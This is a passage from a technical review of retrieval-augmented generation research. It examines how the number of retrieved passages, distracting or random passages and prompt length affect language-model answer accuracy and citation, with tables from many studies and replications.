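In *AuthTrace*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied k on 2,099 questions about 860 works by five modern Chinese writers. About two in five of the questions need evidence from more than one work. Each question draws only on its own author's works, so even the irrelevant chunks share the style, vocabulary and themes of the relevant ones, which should make extra chunks unusually harmful. The system split the works into 300-character chunks, and the reader was GLM-5.1, a 2026 model.

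| k | Share of the evidence retrieved (%) | Share of chunks that support the answer (%) | Answer correctness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.2 | 20.8 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 74.1 | 12.7 | 59.9 |
| 15 | 76.7 | 9.9 | 61.4 |

Correctness was still rising at k = 15, even though nine in ten chunks were useless. Going from 5 to 10 chunks added 5.1 points, but going from 10 to 15 added only 1.5. Fifteen chunks total about 4,500 characters, a very short prompt for a model that accepts 200,000 tokens, so the peak could be well beyond the range tested.

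When a question needs several documents, the retriever has much more left to find. At k = 10, it had found 91% of the evidence for questions that rely on one document, 55% for two, and 32% for three or more. Correctness also fell, from 72.8 to 43.0 to 32.7. Harder questions explain only part of that drop, since the same reader scored 81.6, 71.1 and 69.8 when given all the gold evidence and nothing else.

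Another system in the comparison, HippoRAG2, finds articles through a graph of the facts in them and passes on ten whole articles instead of ten chunks. Based on average article length, that is about five times as much text as 15 chunks. Only 2.1% of the text it supplied counted as supporting evidence, yet it scored 69.1, the best of the five retrieval and memory systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that the text around a quotation may help the reader interpret it, even if that text supports nothing by itself.

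Another reader model, GPT-4.1-mini, was less tolerant of irrelevant text. On questions that need three or more documents, it scored 56.7 with HippoRAG2's articles and 68.1 with passages from a system that first organises the works into themed wiki pages. Both systems found about 70% of the evidence, but evidence made up nearly three times as large a share of the wiki system's text. The two kinds of text also differ in form, so irrelevant material may not account for the whole gap.

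In *AuthTrace*, GLM-5.1 scored only 27.9 when given 150,000 characters of an author's work. The system filled the prompt with documents in alphabetical order by filename, so for longer collections it often left out the ones the question needed. The low score is therefore weak evidence that too much text hurt the model's accuracy.

Long answers are another case where later chunks can add something. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, used 4,162 questions from ten fields, with reference answers of a sentence or more. They had Llama 3 70B split each answer into separate claims and check them one by one. An answer's F1 score combines the share of its claims that are correct with the share of the reference claims that it covers. Going from 5 to 20 chunks had these effects:

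| Measure (%) | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference claims found in the chunks | 61.5 | 77.6 |
| F1 of the answer | 51.7 | 53.4 |
| Claims in the answer that the chunks support | 88.1 | 92.2 |
| Wrong claims in the answer that came from the chunks | 34.0 | 35.4 |

The chunks contained 16 points more of the needed information, but the answers improved by less than 2. Wrong claims from the chunks rose only slightly, and claims with no support in the chunks fell, so the answers can't have become much less precise. The reader must have used a smaller share of the information in the chunks, which is a drawback of a larger k even though the answers improved overall.

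In these tests, irrelevant chunks directly caused few errors. Across the eight systems that Ru and colleagues compared, 26% to 37% of the claims in the answers were wrong claims traceable to relevant chunks, and 4% to 6% were wrong claims from irrelevant chunks. The figures for relevant chunks probably overstate the errors, because a claim counts as wrong whenever the reference answer doesn't support it, even if it is true. An unusually large share of the chunks, 52% to 62% depending on the retriever, also contained at least one claim from the reference answer, so an extra chunk often had something to add. The same reasoning fits the late peak that Vladika and Matthes found for long answers.

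### Plateaus that end suddenly

A flat curve describes only the values of k that were tested. In the agent-memory paper, the comparison of k values used MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and chunks of about 256 tokens each.

| k | Score (%) | Difference from k = 15 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 | −11.7 | −14.1 to −9.4 |
| 5 | 47.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 to +0.4 |
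| 10 | 47.6 | −0.8 | −2.2 to +0.7 |
| 15 | 48.3 | – | – |
| 30 | 48.1 | −0.2 | −1.4 to +0.9 |
| 60 | 47.9 | −0.4 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| 120 | 33.7 | −14.6 | −16.8 to −12.3 |

From 5 to 60 chunks, the differences in the reader's performance were small enough to be chance. At 120 chunks, it did worse than with a single chunk. Testing only up to 60 would have suggested that k had little effect on this reader.

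The drop is too large to be noise, but its cause is unclear. Between 60 and 120 chunks, the prompt doubled in length and the reranker lost most of its influence. The reranker chooses from 128 candidates, so it can discard the worst 68 at k = 60 but only eight at k = 120. Most of the loss came from questions about long stretches of text and questions with conflicting facts. On the long-stretch questions, k = 60 had been 2.2 points better than the default of 15. The best k therefore differed between tasks even with the same reader and retriever.

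### Correct answers and correct citations

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer questions and give the numbers of the lines that support each answer. The questions come from MultiHop-RAG, a collection of 609 news articles, and each needs two to four facts from different articles. The table below covers a pilot of only 50 questions. "Both" means the answer was correct and the model cited every required line in its prompt.

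| k | Questions with all facts in the prompt | GPT-5: answer | GPT-5: both | Claude Sonnet 4.5: answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5: both | Gemini 3 Flash: answer | Gemini 3 Flash: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 58% | 34% | 42% | 26% | 38% | 26% |
| 10 | 28% | 60% | 26% | 48% | 22% | 44% | 14% |
| 25 | 44% | 64% | 22% | 62% | 18% | 46% | 18% |
| 50 | 58% | 72% | 20% | 70% | 16% | 64% | 20% |
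| 100 | 64% | 76% | 22% | 68% | 12% | 62% | 18% |
| 200 | 90% | 76% | 22% | 74% | 12% | 66% | 20% |

Answer accuracy rose by 18 to 32 points as the number of chunks increased from 4 to 200 (about 51,000 tokens), but the share of answers with complete citations fell for all three models. The best number of chunks is therefore 100 or 200 for correct answers and 4 for answers that readers can check.

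Banerjee and colleagues explain the fall by the growing number of lines to choose from, which makes it easier for a model to lose track of the ones it used. That is plausible, but the scoring also contributes. With four chunks, GPT-5 got both parts right on 34% of questions, although only 14% of the prompts contained all the facts, because the scoring requires a citation only when the required fact reached the prompt. If a question needs three facts and the model received only one, it has to cite one line instead of three. More of the facts reach the prompt as k grows, so the citation test gets harder, and some of the decline would appear even if the models cited equally well at every k.

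The sample is also small. Each question is worth 2 points, so GPT-5's fall from 34% to 22% amounts to six questions. The gains in answer accuracy are larger, at 9, 16 and 14 questions for the three models. A follow-up tested three open-weight models on 200 questions, comparing 10 chunks with 200 chunks. The share with both parts correct fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 7.5% to 2.0% for a small Nemotron model. For GLM-5.2 it rose from 18.0% to 20.5%, well within the margin of error. When citations were not required, answer accuracy rose for all three models, by 7.5 to 20 points.

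The size of the gap between accuracy and full citation is harder to explain away than its trend. At k = 200, where nearly every fact was in the prompt, GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly and fully cited the evidence for 22%. This matters in law or medicine, where someone has to check the sources, because accuracy can rise while answers remain hard to verify.

### What decides the direction

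*VELD-QA* gives enough detail for a rough estimate of how increasing k from one retrieved page to three affects two readers. The estimate relies on the assumption that the share of gold pages retrieved equals the share of questions with their evidence in the prompt.

ColPali finds 63% of the gold pages at k = 1 and 83% at k = 3. The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra score 35 to 39 points lower when the gold page is missing, and about 3 points lower when surplus pages accompany it. Moving from k = 1 to k = 3 therefore raises their accuracy by about 34 points on the 20% of questions whose gold page is newly found, and lowers it by about 3 points on the 63% whose gold page was already found. The gain is 0.20 × 34, or nearly 7 points, and the loss is 0.63 × 3, or about 2, so overall accuracy rises by about 5 points.

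ColQwen2 finds the gold page for 69% of questions at k = 1 and 88% at k = 3. When the gold page is in the prompt, surplus pages lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 26 points, so going from one page to three loses 0.69 × 26, or about 18 points, on questions whose gold page was already found. The newly found pages can add at most 0.20 × 74, or about 15 points, even if surplus pages cause all the model's errors on questions with the gold page in the prompt and it answers none correctly without that page. Going from one page to three therefore lowers accuracy by at least 3 points, assuming that surplus pages do equal harm wherever the gold page ranks.

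A decline is therefore likely when the retriever has already found the evidence for most questions, when one passage is enough for an answer, and when the reader is small or dates from 2024 or earlier. It also becomes likely for almost any reader as the prompt approaches a length the model handles badly, and this can happen without warning. The decline tends to be small or absent when the evidence is spread over several documents, when the answer can include many facts, and when the reader is one of the strongest models of 2026.

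## Why do some irrelevant passages mislead the model while others do not?

An irrelevant passage is most likely to mislead the model when it contains something that could pass for the answer, such as a date connected to the subject of the question. Passages on the same topic without a plausible answer do much less harm, and passages on unrelated topics do almost none. Retrieval tends to select the harmful kind because the retriever and the model often mistake the same passages for answers.

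### Measuring the distracting effect

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replace the yes-or-no label "distractor" with a number. They show a reader the question and one irrelevant passage. The prompt tells the reader to answer from the passage, not to use its own knowledge, and to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

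$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A score near 0 means that the reader almost certainly abstains, as it should. A score near 1 means that it almost certainly answers.

The researchers put NO-RESPONSE in the prompt where the answer would go, run the reader model over the whole text once, and look up the probability it gave to the first token of that phrase, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. To make sure the passages are irrelevant, they discard any that contain the accepted answer. They also use a second model, which judges whether one text implies another, to discard any passage that implies the answer.

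The score does not measure whether the reader's answer would be wrong. A passage gets the same score whether it misleads the reader or the reader ignores the instruction and answers correctly from parametric knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the score only to compare passages for the same question, since a habit of answering from memory should raise all of those scores about equally. Poor instruction-following also inflates the score. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, often answers regardless of the passage, so most passages get high scores with it. A reader that declines in other words, such as "The passage does not mention this", would probably count as distracted too, because the score depends only on the first token of NO-RESPONSE.

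The test also shows the reader one passage at a time, so it doesn't measure whether a high-scoring passage does harm when the prompt also includes the right passage.

### What the misleading passages contain

Amiraz and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors of four types:

- Related topic: a passage about something close to the question, without the answer. For a question about Abraham Lincoln's date of birth, it might give his son's.
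- Hypothetical: a passage that describes a situation in which the answer would be different, such as what ancient Roman couples did on a fifth anniversary.
- Negation: a passage that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it.
- Modal statement: a passage that gives a wrong answer with a warning that it is uncertain.

One question in the study asks which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, the film Willie Nelson wrote it for. The related-topic passage lists other Nelson songs and the films that used them, such as "Always on My Mind" in *The Soldier*. Its distracting effect was below 0.04 for six of the seven readers tested and 0.34 for Falcon-3-3B. The modal passage reports a popular but mistaken belief that "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 0.97 to 1.00 for the three readers with 3 billion parameters,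 0.31 to 0.44 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B.

When Falcon-3-3B received the gold passage followed by the modal one, it answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the related-topic passage replaced the modal one, it answered correctly. The related-topic passage connects films to other songs, while the modal passage connects a film to the right song, with only a disclaimer to show that this connection should not be used. Small models seem to miss the disclaimer.

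The four labels are loose, though. The modal passage calls the belief incorrect, which makes it more of a negation. The printed negation passage, for a question about who started "roses are red", is only partly a negation. It denies that Shakespeare, Byron or Chaucer wrote the rhyme, but it also states as fact that such verses began in French poetry, particularly Pierre de Ronsard's. Llama-3.1-8B answered Ronsard, the only name the passage did not deny, instead of Edmund Spenser.

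Of the four generated types, modal statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. Real passages were often more distracting than generated ones. Taking the top irrelevant result from a retriever with a reranker produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other method did.

Real passages can be very distracting because of what they leave out. In another example, the question asks when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the answer is April 2005. A retrieved Wikipedia passage describes a later English dub, which began on the same channel on September 29, 2007. This passage had a distracting effect of 1.00 for all seven readers, and Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even with the gold passage in the prompt. The passage may well be entirely true, but it omits the earlier dub, so someone who had only this passage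 would probably give the same wrong answer. A score of 1.00 therefore doesn't always indicate careless reading, because some distractors are recognisable only next to the gold passage.

Passages that distract one language model tend to distract others. Amiraz and colleagues found very high Spearman correlations between different models' distraction scores, and they argue that the effect depends mostly on the passage itself. If so, a small model could identify the passages likely to mislead a larger one.

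However, Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so two readers can agree on the order of the passages and still differ greatly in how often the passages mislead them. The modal passage about Nelson's song almost never misleads the 70-billion-parameter reader but almost always misleads the smallest ones. Some of the agreement could also come from the questions. If every reader has memorized an answer and gives it regardless of the passage, all the passages for that question will get high scores from all readers. The seven readers are open-weight models from 2024, so the correlations don't show whether the same passages mislead the strongest models of 2026.

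### The cost when the right passage is also there

To test whether the score predicts real errors, Amiraz and colleagues added one distractor to a prompt that already contained the gold passage. They called a distractor weak if its distracting effect was below 0.2 and hard if it was above 0.8. The questions came from Natural Questions, and each accuracy below is an average over the two possible orders of the passages.

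| Reader | Gold passage only (%) | With a weak distractor (%) | With a hard distractor (%) | Loss from the hard distractor (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
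| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

The score passes this test. The hard distractor lowered every reader's accuracy more than the weak one did, even though both prompts contained two passages. Llama-3.3-70B lost about half as much accuracy as Llama-3.2-3B, although the small model did slightly better on the gold passage alone. On these questions, the larger size seems to have improved resistance to distraction but not the ability to find an answer in one clean passage.

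In a controlled test, Jin and colleagues put exactly one gold passage from Natural Questions in every prompt, so recall was fixed and any fall in accuracy had to come from the other passages. They filled the rest of the prompt with growing numbers of irrelevant passages from one of four sources: e5, Contriever (an embedding retriever that is better than BM25 but worse than e5 on these questions), BM25, or a random draw.

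Accuracy generally fell as Jin and colleagues added irrelevant passages, for all three readers (a Gemma 2 chat model, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Passages retrieved by e5 lowered accuracy more than those retrieved by BM25 or chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro withstood random passages but still lost accuracy when the passages came from a retriever. This supports their explanation of why accuracy fell more sharply with e5 than with BM25 in their tests of ordinary retrieval. It also means that popular long-prompt tests, which hide one fact in a mass of unrelated text, overstate how well readers would handle irrelevant passages in a RAG system.

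### Why better retrievers find worse distractors

A retriever gives a high score to a passage that looks like an answer to the question. An irrelevant passage at the top of the ranking therefore tends to look like an answer, so it is likely to mislead the language model too. A better retriever returns fewer irrelevant passages, but those that remain resemble an answer more closely. For example, BM25 might return a passage about *One Piece* that only repeats the words of the question, while an embedding retriever with a reranker is more likely to return one with a date and the right channel.

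Amiraz and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Among the irrelevant passages, the average distracting effect fell steadily from the top rank downwards, for every retrieval method they tried. Adding a reranker raised it within the top five. They also built a retriever that searches for passages near the question but far from the answer. It subtracts the answer's vector from the question's:

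$$E(q, a) = E_Q(q) - \lambda\, E_D(a)$$

With λ = 1, the retrieved passages were less distracting than those from ordinary retrieval. With λ = 2, most were off topic or only weakly distracting, and the average distracting effect was 0.08.

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) measured how often retrieval pipelines return hard distractors. They took 500 questions each from PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA and compared four pipelines: BM25 and the embedding model BGE, each with and without a reranker. They measured distracting effects using Qwen 2.5 7B. With BGE, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. The pipelines with higher recall and precision also had higher distracting effects, both for the most distracting passage in the top k and on average.

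The result for the average is stronger than it first appears, because the researchers gave relevant passages a distracting effect of zero. For a single question,

$$\text{MeanDE@}k = (1 - \text{precision@}k) \times \text{average DE of the irrelevant passages}$$

Suppose two pipelines both have a MeanDE@k of 0.20, but one has a precision of 0.6 and the other 0.2 (invented values). The irrelevant passages then have an average distracting effect of 0.50 in the more precise pipeline and 0.25 in the other. If one pipeline has both higher precision and higher MeanDE@k than another, its irrelevant passages must therefore be more distracting on average.

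The 60% figure is the share of test questions with a passage that scored above 0.8 on its own, although the paper's conclusion describes these passages as lowering accuracy in more than 60% of the questions. The measured drop in accuracy was smaller than that description suggests. In a five-passage prompt with one relevant passage, replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy by 6 to 7 points on average, depending on the hard one's position.

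A better retriever still improves accuracy. When the top five passages were in random order, the same reader answered 51.0% of questions correctly with BM25, 59.8% with BM25 and a reranker, 68.4% with BGE, and 71.0% with BGE and a reranker. The benefit of the extra evidence far outweighed the harm from more misleading distractors. But raising k is risky with a strong retriever, because the next few passages add little recall and are unusually likely to mislead the model.

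The risk of hard distractors is concentrated near the top of the ranking. Like recall@k, the share of questions with a hard distractor in the top k can only grow as k grows, but Cuconasu and colleagues found that passages at low ranks had distracting effects close to zero. They measured only the top 25 passages. If the trend continues, a passage at rank 100 will rarely be a hard distractor, and drops in accuracy at that depth must come from many weak distractors together or from something other than distraction.

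### The claim that random passages help

If passages do more harm the more they resemble an answer, random passages should be nearly harmless. *The Power of Noise* (2024) claimed that they can even raise accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues tested four small reader models on 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, adding either distractors or random Wikipedia passages to the gold passage. They compressed the models to 4-bit precision and limited each answer to 15 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent when the gold passage is next to the question, the layout in which random passages did best. Dashes mark prompts too long for the model.

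| Passages added to the gold one | Llama 2 7B, distractors | Llama 2 7B, random | MPT 7B, random | Phi-2, random | Falcon 7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 21.5 | 44.4 | 43.3 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 21.3 | 45.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 29.3 | 43.1 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 56.1 | 29.1 | 42.6 | 37.0 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 | – | – | – |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 | – | – | – |

Distractors clearly did more harm than random passages, with a difference of almost 19 points for Llama 2 when eight passages were added. The evidence that adding random passages improves accuracy over the gold passage alone is much weaker. MPT gained about 8 points from a very low start. Llama 2 lost 8 points with one random passage, recovered as more were added, and peaked only 2 points above its starting accuracy. Phi-2 gained slightly and then fell back, and Falcon lost accuracy throughout. The order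 of the passages also mattered a great deal. When the gold passage was farthest from the question, adding four random passages lowered Llama 2's accuracy by about 25 points.

The paper's best-known figure, a 35% improvement, comes from a more realistic test in which the prompt was not guaranteed to contain the gold passage. Llama 2 answered 18.7% of questions correctly with Contriever's top four passages, and 25.3% when 15 random Wikipedia passages came before them. The gain is 6.6 points, or about 35% of the starting score. Accuracy was 27.9% with Reddit posts in place of the random Wikipedia passages, and 26.3% with strings of random words. Cuconasu and colleagues advised retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random ones. They suggested that a very short prompt may make the model's attention too narrow, but left the question open.

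Adding random words also helped, which suggests that the improvement did not come from the content of the added text. The starting score is also suspiciously low. Contriever's top four passages contained an answer for 48% of the questions, so the reader failed on most of the questions whose answers it had been given.

### Replications

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, first repeated the experiments as published, with Llama 2 and MPT, and got nearly the same results, including the large gain from adding random passages to retrieved ones. They then added the formatting that chat models are trained to use around a user's message, which the original prompt lacked, and raised the output limit from 15 to 100 tokens. They also removed the instructions to answer in at most five tokens and to reply NO-RES if no passage held the answer. The table compares the original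 and changed settings at full numerical precision, with the gold passage next to the question in every prompt.

| Reader | Original prompt and limit, gold only (%) | Original, with 14 random (%) | Revised, gold only (%) | Revised, with 14 random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
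| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised settings, all five readers did slightly worse when they received random passages. With the original prompt, only Llama 3 showed a real gain. When it received the gold passage alone, nearly three quarters of its outputs contained a blank to fill in, followed by a copy of the instruction about five tokens. Adding random passages made such outputs less common, which raised accuracy by more than 50 points without making the model read any better.

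Llama 2 had a different problem. When Mazuryk and colleagues added the chat formatting and the longer limit but kept the NO-RES option, its accuracy was 54.7% with the gold passage alone and 68.9% with 14 random passages added. More than half of its wrong outputs in the gold-only prompts contained NO-RES, even though the gold passage contained the answer. Once they removed that option and the five-token request, adding random passages no longer improved accuracy. In both models, random passages had helped mostly because the prompt worked badly when it was short.

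This finding also matters for the distracting effect, because the prompt used to measure it contains a similar instruction to abstain. A reader that often abstains even when given the gold passage will also show low distracting effects, and some of its apparent caution will be a general tendency not to answer.

In their replication, Mazuryk and colleagues tested the revised settings only with a gold passage in the prompt, so the 35% result for retrieved passages has not been checked in the same way. With another prompt that let the models reply that they were unsure, Qwen2.5 still gained 2 points from random passages, while the other four models lost accuracy.

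*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024) had also reported benefits from some kinds of noise. It tests each type of noise alongside the gold passage on seven question sets. False statements, passages that are on topic but lack the answer, and spelling errors lowered accuracy. Off-topic text, mixed data such as links, and strings of words that don't form a proper sentence raised accuracy, and the word strings helped most. The harmful types fit the other evidence on distractors. The helpful types resemble the random words in *The Power of Noise*, and their results are also worth checking for refused and malformed answers.

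The only attempt to extend the claim to long answers is a master's dissertation at the Indian Statistical Institute. Samanta (2026), in *Reproducing and Analyzing the “Lost in the Middle” and “The Power of Noise”*, tested Llama 2 7B, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One set of prompts contained the reference answer instead of the gold passage. When 24 random documents came before that answer, Llama 2's ROUGE-L score, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference, rose from 0.21 to 0.49. Samanta concludes that noise improves long answers.

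That conclusion is hard to accept, because nine distractors raised the same score from 0.21 to 0.39. Samanta suggests that a model given only the reference answer may paraphrase it, while a model given that answer among other documents may copy it more closely. Copying raises the overlap score without improving the answer. Samanta also devised two measures that compare answers statement by statement and sentence by sentence, and adding random documents to the gold passage lowered Phi-3-mini's scores on both.

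The dissertation's last experiment mixes random documents with distractors. Its table appears to show higher scores with random documents, although Samanta's discussion favours distractors. The table's labels list the number of random documents first, and its two extremes match the results of the separate runs. For Llama 2 with nine added documents, the score is 0.39 when all nine are distractors and 0.43 when all are random. The dissertation also prints identical figures for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 in one test of passage position, so all of its numbers need some caution.

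Results for Qwen2.5 7B suggest how much the type of irrelevant passage matters. With the gold passage in the prompt, adding 14 random passages lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points in Mazuryk and colleagues' revised test, while adding a single hard distractor lowered it by 8.7 points in Amiraz and colleagues' test. Both tests used Natural Questions. The prompts and the position of the gold passage differed, so the exact ratio means little, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

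## Is the cause misleading content, longer text or the number of documents?

Misleading content seems to cause most of the accuracy loss in prompts of up to a few thousand tokens. In prompts of tens of thousands of tokens, longer text also lowers accuracy, mainly for small or older models and on tasks that need reasoning. There is weaker evidence that the number of separate documents affects accuracy independently of their content and length.

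Raising k from 5 to 20 adds fifteen documents, their tokens, and any distractors among them. To find out which of these lowers accuracy, researchers build prompts that change one and keep at least one other fixed.

### The same amount of text in fewer documents

*More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the prompt length constant. It used two question sets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs from different articles, two to four of which contain the necessary facts. Each 2WikiMultiHopQA question comes with ten, two of which contain the facts. The rest are distractors on related topics. The prompts average about 2,400 tokens for MuSiQue and 1,850 for 2WikiMultiHopQA.

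The researchers made versions with fewer documents in three steps:

1. They chose a number of documents. For MuSiQue this was 20, 15, 10, 8 or only the supporting paragraphs, and for 2WikiMultiHopQA it was 10, 8, 4 or 2.
2. They kept every supporting paragraph and filled the remaining places with randomly chosen distractors. Each smaller set is part of the larger ones, so no version introduces a new distractor.
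3. They went back to the Wikipedia articles and added the text before and after each remaining paragraph until the prompt reached its original length. The supporting facts stayed in about the same positions.

Most models did better on the versions with fewer documents, by 5% to 10% on MuSiQue and 10% to 20% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so length was not the only factor. This held for the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o families, though the effect was weaker in the smaller models. Both sizes of Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion parameters) and the older Qwen2 scored about the same however many documents they received.

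For Llama 3.1 70B on MuSiQue, Levy and colleagues also report F1 scores by prompt length:

| Prompt length (tokens) | 2–4 documents | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2,000 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2,000–2,500 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 2,500–3,000 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Over 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The score fell by 2 to 9 points between the fewest documents and the most. Most of the fall came after the eighth document.

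However, the third step also changes the content. The distractor paragraphs were chosen because they resemble the question, but the text around them was not. So versions with fewer documents probably contain less misleading text. In the smallest version, all the text comes from the articles that hold the answer, and some of it may help the model answer.

A second test suggests that content matters. Levy and colleagues replaced the related distractors with random Wikipedia paragraphs. As the number of documents rose, the larger models improved on MuSiQue, but scores fell sharply on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If adding documents were harmful in itself, scores should have fallen on both. The researchers' explanation for the difference also concerns content. A supporting paragraph has about ten sentences in MuSiQue but only two in 2WikiMultiHopQA, so models may depend more on related text in 2WikiMultiHopQA.

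Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the wording of the prompt or the order of the documents. They also tested only 2 to 20 documents, with distractors that were either closely related or random. It is unclear why, given only the supporting paragraphs, GPT-4o scored 0.35 on MuSiQue while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.62. Levy and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfits, but the prompt let models declare a question unanswerable, and GPT-4o may have done so more often.

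### The same number of passages with milder competitors

*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) kept the number and length of passages fixed and changed only how well they matched the question. Each prompt held 20 passages of 50 words from SQuAD's Wikipedia paragraphs, and one passage contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were BM25's highest-ranked passages without the answer. The milder version kept four of those and replaced the other 15 with passages from far down the ranking. Both versions came to about 1,500 tokens.

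The milder snippets are ordinary Wikipedia text, so both versions contain natural prose. The table shows the results for two small reader models, with the last column calculated from the others.

| Reader and measure | Gold snippet only | With 19 hard snippets | With 4 hard and 15 mild snippets | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, exact match (%) | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 21% |
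| Phi-2, F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact match (%) | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 | 23% |

Replacing the hard snippets improved every score, and only Qwen's gain in exact match was small enough that it could be due to chance. Since the text length and the number of snippets stayed the same, the improvement must come from the content.

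Misleading content probably explains more than a quarter of the loss, with longer text and the number of documents explaining the rest. A quarter is closer to a minimum because even the milder prompts contained the four snippets that BM25 ranked highest, which are probably the most misleading. Amiraz and colleagues found that a single hard distractor lowered the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter models by about 11 points.

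The result also depends on snippet length. With 80-word snippets, the 19 hard ones lowered Qwen's exact match only from 31.0% to 29.5%. Replacing 15 of them recovered none of that loss, though F1 rose by 0.020, compared with 0.068 for the shorter snippets. Repantis and colleagues suggest that a longer snippet keeps more of the text that supports the answer, which makes that snippet easier to tell apart from the others. They also note that two compact models and one set of questions cannot represent all RAG systems.

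### Longer prompts with nothing misleading in them

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of length by putting filler between the evidence and the question. In one task, the prompt lists the values of 50 variables, followed by the filler and a question about the sum of three of them. The other tasks are school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

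Du and colleagues also asked the models to recite the evidence and the question word for word. With essays as filler and inputs of about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. They conclude that the model could find the evidence but failed to use it. But the two tests were separate runs, and a model that can copy a text on request may still overlook part of it while solving a problem.

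Essays might distract the model a little, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, the accuracy of Llama and Mistral 7B still fell by between 7% and 48%, depending on the task. When the researchers put all the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not process it, but kept the evidence at the same distance from the question. Accuracy fell by 8 to 50 points.

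Performance dropped much less in the larger commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of spaces, GPT-4o lost 0 to 7 points and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4. The paper also reports a loss of 68 points for Claude on MMLU, but its Claude results contain identical figures for two tasks, so that number may be a mistake.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is not a fair test of length because it leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions, which models never encounter in training. Liu gave small models a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and asked for the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time with about 32,000 tokens of visible filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), but 48% to 54% of the time when Liu masked the same filler.

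Spaces also seem to lower accuracy more than other filler does. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral filler, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with spaces, all at 4,096 tokens. Much of the loss that Du and colleagues measured with masking and spaces may therefore occur because the input is unusual.

Their result with essays, which are ordinary text, remains. Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so the two papers don't contradict each other there. Long text that isn't misleading may have little effect when a model only has to look up a fact, and more when it has to work something out.

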